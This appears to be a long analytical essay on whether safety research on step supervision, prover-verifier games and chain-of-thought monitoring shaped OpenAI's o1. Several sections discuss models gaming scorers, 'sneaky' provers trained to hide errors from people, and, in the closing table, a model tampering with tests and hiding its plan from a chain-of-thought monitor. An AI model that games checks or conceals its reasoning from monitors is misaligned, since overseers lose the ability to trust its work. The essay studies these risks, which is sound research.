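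In the talk, however, Lightman also gave the power of RLHF as one of his reasons for the project, which he described as applying human feedback to single steps. Safety researchers had developed RLHF, so they indirectly influenced the step scorer whether or not the alignment argument persuaded anyone on the team. Whether this influence reached o1 depends on how OpenAI trained it.

### Why Sutskever cannot be assigned to one side

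Sutskever is the only one of the four foundational contributors who held a leading position in safety research. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when the paper came out. In July 2023 he became co-leader, with Leike, of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

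Sutskever was also close to the work that led to o1. In November 2023, news leaked of Q*, an internal project that had done well on math problems, and The Decoder wrote that he was reportedly responsible for developing it. TechCrunch describes Q*, later renamed Strawberry, as the direct forerunner of o1 and names him among the leaders of the o1 project.

Sutskever's presence on both the paper and the o1 list is weak evidence of influence, because two competing explanations both predict it. He could have pushed OpenAI towards models that reason in readable steps as a leader of safety research. He could also have been listed because a chief scientist puts his name to important work of every kind, and he joined Superalignment only after the paper came out. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. Telling the explanations apart would require a record of his reasons, such as a message in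 which he backed the project because people could check the models' reasoning. Without one, the overlap looks like influence only because he has been labelled a safety advocate.

Leike's case is clearer. He and Sutskever both left OpenAI in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024), four months before o1 came out. Sutskever is credited on o1, so leaving early probably does not explain why Leike is not. More likely, Leike did little direct work on o1.

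### How far the overlap moves the odds

At least four of the step-supervision paper's ten authors became foundational contributors to o1. This may be evidence that the safety case for process supervision changed when or how OpenAI built o1. Its strength depends on how likely the overlap would have been if the safety case had made no difference.

That depends mostly on how likely OpenAI's mathematics researchers were to build its first reasoning model anyway. Call this probability q. Suppose that if they built it, there was a 90% chance of at least four authors becoming foundational contributors, and that if some other group built it, the chance was 5%. Then:

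P(overlap without influence) = 0.9 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q)

With q at 70%, this comes to 0.645. If the safety case mattered because it persuaded the authors, who then built o1 themselves, the probability of the overlap would be about 0.9, giving a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.645, or 1.4. But the safety case could also have worked through other people, for instance by persuading a manager to ask for readable reasoning. Then the same people would probably have done the work, and the overlap would be no more likely than without influence. If the two routes are equally likely, the ratio falls to 1.2. These inputs are all guesses, but the table shows how much the result depends on q.

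| Chance that the mathematics researchers would have built it anyway (q) | Ratio if influence worked only through the authors | Ratio if it was equally likely to work through others |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The 2021 paper and MathGen's purpose both suggest that q was high, probably between 70% and 90%. The overlap then raises a starting probability of 20% to between 21% and 26%. A ratio of 3 requires believing that OpenAI would probably have given its first reasoning model to people who had not been working on mathematical reasoning. That seems unlikely, because the company had used mathematics as a test of reasoning since 2021. Treating the authors as a random sample of employees would give a ratio in the thousands, but that figure would reflect only how far they are from a random sample.

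Leike's absence from the o1 list is slight evidence against influence. If he had a 30% chance of appearing on it with influence and 20% without, his absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.8, or about 0.9. Multiplying this by the ratio of 1.2 for the overlap gives about 1.05.

The overlap is more useful as a hoop test. The safety case could hardly have shaped o1 if none of the model's builders had heard of it, but at least four of the main builders had put their names to the argument in the 2023 paper, and Lightman had presented it in public. They had the opportunity to act on it, but evidence of why they built o1 as they did would have to come from another source.

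## What the citations between step-supervision papers show

Citations are one possible source of evidence, because researchers usually cite earlier work in a sentence that shows what they took from it. After Ought's essay of April 2022, four technical papers addressed the grading of reasoning steps. At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared process and outcome supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published their paper in May 2023. In *Math-Shepherd*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a way to label steps without people. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers described how they trained their reasoning model and why they gave up on grading steps. The table lists what each group used the earlier work for.

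| Citing authors | Earlier work | What they use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Ought | A safety concern, and the distinction between process and outcomes |
| Lightman and colleagues | Ought | The safety argument |
| Lightman and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues | The method, a result to compare with, and a safety risk |
| Shao and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues | The method, the cost of human labels, results to compare with, and a set of test problems |
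| DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* | All three of the earlier technical papers | A method it tried and dropped, ways of choosing among solutions, and the same test problems |

### From Ought to DeepMind

Uesato and colleagues cite Ought's essay for the worry that a system trained on outcomes may adopt strategies that people find hard to understand. They also cite it as earlier work that distinguished process from outcomes, a distinction they believed nobody had yet studied in an experiment.

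The safety essay may have influenced DeepMind, but influence also ran the other way. Uesato had discussed the subject with Stuhlmüller and Byun and commented on a draft of their essay. In November 2020, he and five other researchers, including Richard Ngo, had also published a version of the safety argument in a paper on how to stop a system from gaining reward by tampering with its feedback. The 2022 paper refers readers to it for the formal argument. The citation therefore shows that DeepMind's experiment had a safety motive, but not that the motive came from Ought.

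### What DeepMind's experiment found

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on a set of school word problems that OpenAI had released in 2021. Their most process-based method trained the model to imitate full solutions written by people. For their most outcome-based method, they showed the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each problem. They then trained it to imitate the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle.

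They also trained two scorers. The outcome scorer learned to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. The process scorer learned from 9,856 step labels, which came from people marking the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers chose among them by majority vote or with a scorer.

They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step. They kept the two measures separate for a safety reason. Anyone with an answer key can discard solutions with wrong answers, but can't use it to find faulty steps in solutions with right answers.

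| Training | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answer | Faulty working behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
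| Reinforcement learning on the outcome scorer's ratings | Outcome scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Models trained with outcome supervision got nearly as many final answers right, and their labels were only a few characters per problem instead of a full solution. But more of their right answers came from faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day and the model has to work out how many he uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and got the correct answer, 12.

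The figures for faulty working are rough, because they come from 200 solutions per model and the checkers often disagreed. The 19.8% is an average. The rate is 7.9% counting only errors that both checkers found, and 31.7% counting errors that either found.

The outcome scorer was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspected that the scorer found it easier to recognise a good step than to work out the answer itself. Training the model against this scorer instead of directly on final answers cut faulty working from 12.4% to 5.5%. A laboratory reading this paper could reasonably have concluded that it didn't need to pay people to grade steps.

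Uesato and colleagues warned against generalising from mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. In other settings, bad behaviour such as manipulating users may improve the outcome. They therefore recommended outcome supervision where the result can be checked reliably and completely, and process supervision elsewhere. They expected developers who relied on outcomes to patch the measure each time they noticed a system gaming it, and to miss the subtler cases.

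They also acknowledged that process supervision is demanding. A program can optimise a chip layout for power and area, but judging each design decision takes an expert. They suggested that AI could help people make these judgements, through iterated amplification or through debate, which their co-author Geoffrey Irving had proposed. They noted that a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produces its answer.

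### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Lightman and colleagues took much more from DeepMind than from Ought. They cite Ought's essay once, in a paragraph on alignment near the end, but cite Uesato and colleagues throughout and say that they follow a similar methodology. OpenAI's experiment repeats DeepMind's comparison of scorers, but uses a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. Lightman and colleagues also thank Uesato and Francis Song, another author of the DeepMind paper, for feedback.

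This is the strongest of the links between the papers, because the design of the experiment in OpenAI's 2023 paper clearly draws on DeepMind's work. It is good evidence that safety-motivated research at DeepMind shaped the OpenAI paper.

The citations are weaker evidence that OpenAI would not have graded steps without DeepMind's paper. In June 2022, five months before that paper, Yifei Li and colleagues published a scorer trained on step labels that a program produced by matching intermediate results. When Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tried that approach, 15.9% of answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% for the scorer trained on human labels. OpenAI's team also knew Li's paper, which they cite for a voting technique. They would probably have come across the idea of scoring steps without DeepMind, though perhaps with less reason to pay for human labels.

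DeepMind's finding also changed when Lightman and colleagues cited it. DeepMind's researchers had reported that outcome supervision reached similar accuracy to process supervision with less labelling, whereas Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision reached similar accuracy with less data. Both can be true, because a final answer is a much shorter label than a written solution, and DeepMind's process scorer trained on far fewer solutions than its outcome scorer. However, the process scorer began as a copy of the outcome scorer, so it also benefited from the larger dataset.

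### Step labels without people

Shao and colleagues, who worked at DeepSeek and several universities, wanted to avoid the cost of human labels. To grade a step, they had a model finish the solution from that point eight times, and counted the step as good if any attempt reached the right answer. In a variant, the grade is the fraction of attempts that succeed, so three successes out of eight gives 0.375. They labelled about 440,000 solutions with the all-or-nothing version. On a sample of 160 steps, their best labels matched human grades 86% of the time.

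They then used the resulting scorer in reinforcement learning. Mistral-7B, a small model, initially solved 28.6% of the MATH competition problems, which OpenAI had also used. Training with a learned outcome scorer raised this to 31.3%, and training with the step scorer instead raised it to 33.0%. This is direct evidence that step rewards can help to train a solver, which OpenAI's 2023 paper had not tested. But the researchers did not compare either method with reinforcement learning that checks answers against a key instead of using a learned scorer.

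The method grades steps by their results. When a model simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the 6s, it will almost certainly go on to write 1/4, so the invalid step would earn a good label. No person judges the step, although Ought and Lightman et al. both thought human judgement was what made process supervision safer. By the end of 2023, step supervision was spreading without the safety argument. Shao et al. justify grading steps on the grounds that it locates errors precisely and resembles the way people assess reasoning, and they do not cite Ought's essay.

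### The missing paper on o1

OpenAI released o1 nine months after *Math-Shepherd* and published no paper on how it trained the model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's chains of thought, notes that of R1, o1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, only R1 has known implementation details. Citations therefore can't show whether OpenAI used the step scorer for o1, the most important model for this question, or tried it and abandoned it.

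Only a statement about how OpenAI trained o1 would help. Citations in OpenAI's launch material or later papers would be a poor substitute, because researchers often test models on the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues set aside for their own evaluation. DeepSeek cites their paper for that reason.

However, the lack of such a statement is little evidence against influence. OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep its training methods private whether or not they included step supervision, so its silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

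### DeepSeek-R1 as a test

DeepSeek did publish its method, which makes R1 the best public test of whether a reasoning model needs step supervision. The researchers first trained a version called R1-Zero. A program rewarded it for a correct final answer, or for code that passed a set of tests, and for putting its reasoning in the required format. It wrote 16 solutions to each question, and training compared each solution's reward with those of the others:

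A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 solutions have the right format and four have the right answer, so they differ only in the reward of 1 or 0 for the answer. That reward averages 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct solution gets about +1.7, which makes everything in it more likely in future, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Every step in a solution gets the same signal, so training makes even the good steps in a failed solution less likely.

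R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. R1, the finished model, scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with 79.2% for o1.

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. Human labels did not scale, and automatic labels might be poor. The researchers also concluded that a model in training inevitably learns to exploit a learned scorer, and that retraining the scorer to keep up took extra resources and was complicated. They still thought such scorers were good at ranking finished solutions, and cautioned that their failure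 did not mean the method could never work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, gives the same account and adds that the group wanted to stop depending on supervised data, which took a long time to gather.

Ought had argued for supervising the process because systems would learn to game outcomes, while DeepSeek rejected a form of process supervision because models learned to game the scorer. These positions are compatible because answers in mathematics can be checked against a key by a rule, which is much harder to fool than a neural network that estimates the quality of a step. DeepSeek's choice follows the advice that Uesato and colleagues gave in 2022.

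Their concern about readability also had some support. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language when it trained R1. This made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek accepted that because people preferred reasoning they could read. A company can evidently give up a little performance for legible reasoning without giving safety as its reason, so legible reasoning in o1 would not by itself be evidence that safety advocates influenced it.

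The overlap of names at OpenAI is poor evidence that o1 used step supervision, because DeepSeek had a proportionally similar overlap and built R1 without it. Four of the nine authors of *Math-Shepherd*, which automated step supervision, are among R1's 18 core contributors. One of them, Peiyi Wang, had worked on *Math-Shepherd* as an intern at DeepSeek. He and Daya Guo then showed that outcome rewards alone could produce long chains of thought, and the two created R1-Zero. This one case can't show what OpenAI did.

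R1 does not show that reasoning models would have appeared without o1, because it came out four months later, after OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning on a chain of thought worked. DeepSeek also acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. To test whether a model could learn to reason without such examples, DeepSeek applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out the month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 competition, compared with 7.9% for the version trained to follow instructions. That rules out copied reasoning as the only explanation, but OpenAI's success might still have persuaded DeepSeek that the experiment was worth running.

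Liu and colleagues reported that outcome rewards were still the usual choice in 2026, but DeepSeek had returned to grading reasoning in November 2025. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a team including Zhihong Shao, another author of *Math-Shepherd*, trained a model to judge whether proofs were rigorous and used its judgements to reward a second model that wrote them. Proofs often have no final answer to check, and the team also argued that a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. The judge graded whole proofs, so this is not step supervision in OpenAI's sense. The work suggests that feedback on reasoning becomes more useful as outcomes become harder to verify.

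### What a citation can show

Citations are a noisy record of influence. In 1975, Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan examined references in physics papers and judged about two-fifths of them perfunctory, meaning that the citing paper did not really need them. In the 1980s, Michael and Barbara MacRoberts read a small sample of papers for signs of earlier work and found that the references covered only about 30% of the work they detected.

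Economists have found similar problems with patents. Juan Alcácer and Michelle Gittelman reported in 2006 that patent examiners had added about two-thirds of the citations on the average American patent. An inventor is unlikely to have learned from a patent that an examiner added later. When Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Michael Fogarty surveyed inventors, the inventors recognised no influence behind about half of the citations. But inventors were more likely to have learned from a patent they cited than from a similar one they did not, so citations are some evidence of influence.

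The two main citations in OpenAI's 2023 paper fall on opposite sides of Moravcsik and Murugesan's distinction. Without Uesato and colleagues' work, the paper would have lacked the experiment it extended and a result to explain. Without Ought's work, it would have lacked one reference in the discussion, but its experiments would have been the same. A team that included Jan Leike might well have cited a prominent safety essay out of courtesy. If the chance of citing it was 90% when the safety case had motivated the work and 60% when it had not, the likelihood ratio for the 2023 paper is 1.5. For o1 the ratio is closer to 1, since the researchers could have believed the safety argument in 2023 and still built o1 for other reasons.

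Uncited influence could make the true effect larger than the citations suggest. Lightman and colleagues cite Christiano's 2017 paper on human feedback but nothing on iterated amplification, the proposal behind much of Ought's thinking, so counting references would miss that connection. According to an update to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, by January 2025 the idea was also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". A search for the older term would therefore miss some later work on the idea.

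## Researchers who moved between safety and reasoning teams, and their verifier methods

Researchers who change teams take what they know with them and may never cite it, so citations can miss this kind of influence. OpenAI has named the people who built o1 but has not published its training method, so their earlier work is one of the few clues to what safety research may have contributed to the model.

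The table lists moves confirmed by author lists, o1's credits or news reports. The dates are when the papers and releases came out, so a person may have changed work months earlier.

| Researcher | Earlier work | Later work | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francis Song | DeepMind's paper on process and outcome supervision (November 2022) | Foundational contributor to o1 (September 2024) | Safety-motivated research to reasoning |
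| Jonathan Uesato | The same DeepMind paper | Testing o1 for dangerous capabilities (September 2024) | Safety-motivated research to safety testing |
| Bowen Baker | OpenAI's step-supervision paper (May 2023) | Contributor to o1 and to its internal red teaming (September 2024) | Reasoning to both |
| Yura Burda and Harri Edwards | OpenAI's step-supervision paper (May 2023) | The Superalignment team's verifier paper (July 2024) | Reasoning to safety |
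| Nat McAleese | The Superalignment team's verifier paper (July 2024) | Core contributor to o1 (September 2024) | Safety to reasoning |
| Yining Chen | The Superalignment team's verifier paper (July 2024) | Contributor to o1 (September 2024) | Safety to reasoning |
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of the Superalignment team (from July 2023) | Left OpenAI (May 2024) | Out of the company |

Researchers moved in both directions between safety and reasoning teams. According to a footnote in the verifier paper, Burda, Edwards and Leike did the work while at OpenAI, which implies that all three had left by July 2024. OpenAI's o1 credits omit five of the step-supervision paper's authors, including these three.

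Researchers who stayed at OpenAI may have worked on safety and reasoning at the same time instead of moving from one to the other. OpenAI credits 17 people under both reasoning research and safety for o1. Eric Wallace, for example, is a core contributor and one of the safety leads. McAleese and Chen may also have worked on two projects at once. Leike contributed to the verifier paper, so that research was under way before he left in May 2024. McAleese and Chen also had an ordinary reason to look for a new project, because both leaders of the Superalignment team left that month.

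### What people take with them

Researchers who change teams bring skills, such as keeping a reinforcement learning run stable, but skills alone show only that the new team gained a good engineer. They may also bring a method, such as a way to train a model that scores each reasoning step, or a goal, such as making a model's reasoning easy for people to check. If the new team adopted a method that safety researchers developed, that would show that their research mattered, as it did with RLHF.

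Companies mostly hire for skills. According to TechCrunch, Mark Zuckerberg recruited five o1 researchers for Meta's superintelligence unit less than a year after the model came out, and offered some packages worth more than $100 million. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, became the unit's chief scientist. Meta presumably wanted their methods too, but these moves don't suggest that it had adopted OpenAI's views on safety.

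Francis Song is the most interesting case in the table because, as a foundational contributor, he probably had more say over o1's training than the others. But his move could be evidence for or against the influence of safety research. Safety partly motivated the DeepMind paper he co-wrote, but the lesson he brought from it to OpenAI may have been that outcome supervision was good enough. OpenAI credits Uesato, the paper's first author, as a tester, a role that gave him less opportunity to shape o1 because testing requires an existing model.

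Economists who study hiring have a way to check whether knowledge moved with a person. Patents cite earlier patents, so they can count how often a company cites a recruit's old patents before and after it hires the recruit. A rise is not enough, because the company may have hired the recruit when it was already moving into the same field. In a 2011 study, Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal therefore compared each recruit's patents with similar patents by inventors who had not moved:

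effect of the hire = change in citations to the recruit's patents − change in citations to the similar patents

Suppose a company cites a recruit's patents twice a year before the move and seven times a year afterwards, while its citations to similar patents rise from two to four. The hire then accounts for three of the five extra citations, and growing interest in the field for the other two. Singh and Agrawal found that hiring raised a company's use of the recruit's earlier inventions by about 219% on average. But almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier work, so the total considerably overstates how much their new colleagues learned.

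Nobody can do this calculation for o1 without a paper on its training, but the reasoning behind it is still useful. OpenAI's mathematics researchers had been training models to judge solutions since 2021, so they used such methods heavily whether or not anyone from DeepMind joined them. Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu reported in 2003 that companies learned more from hiring engineers whose expertise was far from the company's own. The expertise of DeepMind's specialists in scoring solutions was about as close to OpenAI's as a recruit's could be, so they probably added skill to a method the team already had.

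If OpenAI was just as keen to put researchers on o1 who were equally skilled but had no connection to safety, the moves show only that it wanted people who could train models to reason. A likelihood ratio of about 1.1 seems generous, and part of it counts the evidence from shared authors again, since Baker is in both counts and Song had advised the team that wrote the step-supervision paper.

A goal that researchers brought to a new team would be easier to detect than a skill, because the team would accept some loss that it would otherwise have refused. In their last project before o1, McAleese and Chen were partly trying to measure that loss.

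### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked how to make a model better at mathematics while keeping its solutions legible, meaning clear enough that a reader would spot any mistake. They used the school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021 and 100,000 more that ChatGPT wrote.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family with reinforcement learning on final answers alone. It got many more problems right, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were correct. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less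 optimised ones. Readers with more time might have done better, but DeepSeek ran into a similar problem with R1-Zero, which it also trained on outcomes. OpenAI's safety researchers had published their warning about this kind of training two months before the first reasoning model came out.

Their remedy was a game between two models, adapted from a 2021 paper by Cem Anil and colleagues. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. In the main experiments, the prover's original training used about 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier's. The researchers hoped that a solution simple enough for a weak model to check would also be simple enough for a person to check.

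Kirchner and colleagues call a prover checkable if its solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them (completeness), and if no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution (soundness). They studied an idealised game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover, which can be any function, gives its best reply. They proved that this game has an equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold. Neural networks come with no such guarantee, so the researchers looked for approximate versions of the two conditions.

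Training ran in rounds. Each round began by training the verifier to score correct solutions to a problem higher than incorrect ones. This step used the same formula that predicts people's choices in RLHF, but with an answer key to determine which solution was better.

The researchers then trained the prover on a separate set of problems. Its prompt told it to be either helpful or sneaky. They took a batch of its solutions to one problem, subtracted the batch's average verifier score from each score, and set the reward like this:

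| Solution | Score relative to the average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 above | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | 2 above | −2 | +2 |
| Correct or wrong | Below | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore loses a point for a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing, but only half a point for a wrong solution that the verifier scores half a point above average. This departs from the theory, in which a correct solution should always earn a helpful prover more than a wrong one. The researchers kept the rule because an alternative that put correctness first trained less well.

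After each round, the researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and restarted training from the original models. The next verifier caught errors that the previous one had missed, so the sneaky prover had to find others. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, and got 75.

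The verifier became harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack it, and after the initial round none beat a verifier 100 times smaller than the prover within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers 1,000 times smaller remained vulnerable until round 4.

The helpful prover kept about half of the accuracy gain from training on answers alone. By the end, contractors judged its solutions as accurately as those of the original model, and they became faster and more accurate from round to round. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the same rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warned that this result came from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, the method has the side effect of teaching the model to write mistakes that people miss, because a single model plays both roles.

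Training for legibility gave up the other half of the gain, the kind of loss Leike had called a legibility tax in 2022. OpenAI had reported a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better, in its 2023 paper on step supervision and a positive one in 2024. Burda, Edwards and Leike were authors of both papers. The results are compatible, because the first came from choosing among finished solutions and the second from training the model that wrote them. But the 2024 experiment is closer to how companies build reasoning models. By mid-2024, people at OpenAI had reason to expect that making o1's reasoning easy to check would reduce its accuracy, and anyone who cared mainly about performance could have cited the 2024 paper against doing so.

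Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding this by separating the chain of thought from the proof that the answer is correct. The model could then reason in any style and write a clear justification afterwards. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* takes up a similar idea, training one model only to be correct and a second to translate its solutions into a checkable form. o1 also writes its chain of thought separately from its answer, but any developer whose model produced long, messy reasoning would probably do the same, so this is weak evidence that McAleese or Chen persuaded anyone.

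Kirchner and colleagues pointed out that, unlike Lightman and colleagues, they took all their labels from final answers and did not use process supervision. Their game also trains the chain of thought to look convincing, which many supporters of chain-of-thought monitoring would want to avoid. *Neural Interactive Proofs* argues that the version of the game they borrowed has important theoretical limitations.

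### The reports of a "universal verifier"

A year after the verifier paper, press reports suggested that OpenAI might have put a similar method into its products. In 2025, The Information's *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5* described the company's difficulties with the model and researchers' hopes that reinforcement learning would overcome them. According to The Decoder's summary of that reporting, *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, OpenAI was increasingly relying on a "universal verifier" that automatically rates a model's responses, even on subjective tasks such as creative writing, and had also used it in the model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

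All of this concerns models that came after o1. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card lists the model's reasoning version as the successor to o3, which followed o1. A safety team's method could have improved these later models, but could not have led to the first reasoning model by this route.

If OpenAI had developed the universal verifier from the Superalignment team's game, it would be the best case of influence since RLHF, but the evidence for that link is thin. The Decoder's summary mentions neither prover-verifier games nor the Superalignment team, and we can't tell from it whether The Information's sources made the connection. Outside commentators did make it. In *proverestimator's shortform*, a pseudonymous forum user, proverestimator, asked whether the universal verifier might resemble prover-estimator debate, a proposal for supervising AI that the user described as similar to OpenAI's prover-verifier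 games. The user also noted that OpenAI's verifier seemed to check every step of a proof, while prover-estimator debate checks only the disputed claims. The user was guessing from press coverage, and the username suggests an existing interest in prover-estimator debate.

OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed the link or described a universal verifier in any detail. The Decoder reports that Jerry Tworek, who led the o1 research, suggested that this reinforcement learning system could become the basis for artificial general intelligence. His suggestion shows how highly he rated the system, but it is not evidence of where the system came from.

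The description also fits the 2024 game only loosely. Kirchner and colleagues needed an answer key to train both models, and left problems without one for future work. A verifier that rates creative writing has to work without a key, like the reward model in RLHF. Reinforcement learning needs some automatic judge wherever answers are hard to check, as DeepSeek's did for proofs in 2025, so the existence of such a judge is little evidence of influence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

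The evidence that the prover-verifier game influenced GPT-5 would be much stronger if GPT-5's training used features that other methods seldom share. One is a prover rewarded for fooling the verifier, and another is a verifier kept deliberately weak so that people can follow the answers it accepts. No report attributes either feature to GPT-5.

Even if a link were confirmed, a reasoning team might have adopted the safety team's method without its goal, which was to keep solutions legible. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the prover performed well but its solutions were hard to read. They suspected that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar verifier, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings. A company that wanted only the performance could have kept their training scheme, used a larger verifier and given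 up legibility.

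## What OpenAI has said about o1's hidden chain of thought

o1 users see a model-written summary of its chain of thought, never the raw text. OpenAI explained why in its launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Noam Brown, one of o1's foundational contributors, discussed the decision soon afterwards on Sequoia Capital's podcast. Pachocki discussed it in a public post in July 2025 and again in *An Alien Mind* in September 2026.

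| Date | Speaker | Reason for hiding the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI | User experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring it, in no stated order of importance |
| Soon after | Brown, to Sequoia Capital | Sharing it has risks, much like sharing a frontier model's weights |
| July 2025 | Pachocki | If users could see it, OpenAI would have an incentive to supervise it |
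| September 2026 | Pachocki | Mainly to protect it from supervision, and secondly to prevent distillation, in which competitors train their own models on the output |

### The reasons given at the time

In the launch post, OpenAI said that a hidden chain of thought might let it "read the mind" of the model, as long as the text was faithful and legible. For example, the company might one day check the text for signs that the model was manipulating a user. This would work only if the model was free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought. It also did not want to show users the unaligned thoughts that might result. It admitted that hiding them had disadvantages, and said it had tried to compensate by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas in its answer.

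This is the most valuable of the four statements because OpenAI made it on the day it released the model. Customers were likely to resent paying for reasoning they couldn't read, so the company had an interest in giving a high-minded reason for hiding it. But OpenAI also listed competitive advantage, which it probably would have left out if it were inventing a motive to look good. The system card for o1-preview, the early version released that day, also reported early experiments in monitoring the chain of thought, so OpenAI was already doing some of what it said it wanted to do.

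Brown gave a different impression. The interviewer praised OpenAI for admitting that it had hidden the chain of thought partly for competitive reasons, and asked whether the decision had been contentious. Brown didn't think so, and compared it to keeping a model's weights private. Companies keep weights private both to stop rivals from copying a model and to stop criminals from misusing it, and he did not say which reason he had in mind. He did not mention monitoring. This is slight evidence that monitoring mattered less to the people who built o1 than the launch post suggests, but Brown was giving a short answer to a question about competition. The decision may also have caused little argument because both the commercial and the safety staff wanted it.

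### What Pachocki added

In July 2025 Pachocki wrote that the potential of faithful, interpretable chains of thought had "significantly influenced the design of our reasoning models, starting with o1-preview". He had become chief scientist four months before o1-preview came out, so he was in a position to know. This is the most direct public statement by anyone at OpenAI that a safety consideration changed a reasoning model.

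Pachocki explained that a chain of thought users can see becomes part of the product, which gives the company an incentive to supervise it and in some cases forces it to. In the launch post, OpenAI said it hid the chain of thought partly because it had left it unsupervised. The two accounts are compatible, since a company has less reason to supervise text that users don't see, and showing them unsupervised text is riskier. DeepSeek's experience supports Pachocki's point. It let users read R1's reasoning, and for their benefit it had trained the model with a reward on the language of that reasoning.

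The 2026 essay also ranks the reasons. Pachocki wrote that preventing distillation was secondary and that keeping the chain of thought monitorable had "explicitly been the bigger priority" throughout development. This doesn't contradict the launch post, which gave no ranking, but he was writing two years later. By then monitoring was OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods worked, so he could easily have come to remember it as the main reason all along. OpenAI's own agents had also attacked another company, Hugging Face, which gave him reason to show that OpenAI had long been careful. But he admitted in the same essay that OpenAI could rely on this monitoring less and less, which he would not have volunteered if he only wanted to advertise it. If OpenAI explicitly ranked its priorities in 2024, it probably has documents that show it, but it has not published any.

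His two statements should count as one source. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduced tests of how well monitoring works as models change, is independent evidence that the company valued monitoring by December 2025. It is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted in 2024.

### Why an unsupervised chain of thought might be candid

The mechanism Pachocki describes depends on what training rewards. If OpenAI rewards only the outcome, the model gains nothing by concealing a bad intention in its chain of thought, because nobody marks it down for having one. Suppose a model earns 1 point when its code passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and tampering with the tests always works. Now suppose the developer adds a monitor that reads the chain of thought and deducts 0.8 points when the model writes that it plans to cheat. With these invented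 numbers, the average rewards are:

| What the model does | Reward for the outcome only | Reward with the monitor's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and says so in its chain of thought | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without saying so | 1 | 1 |

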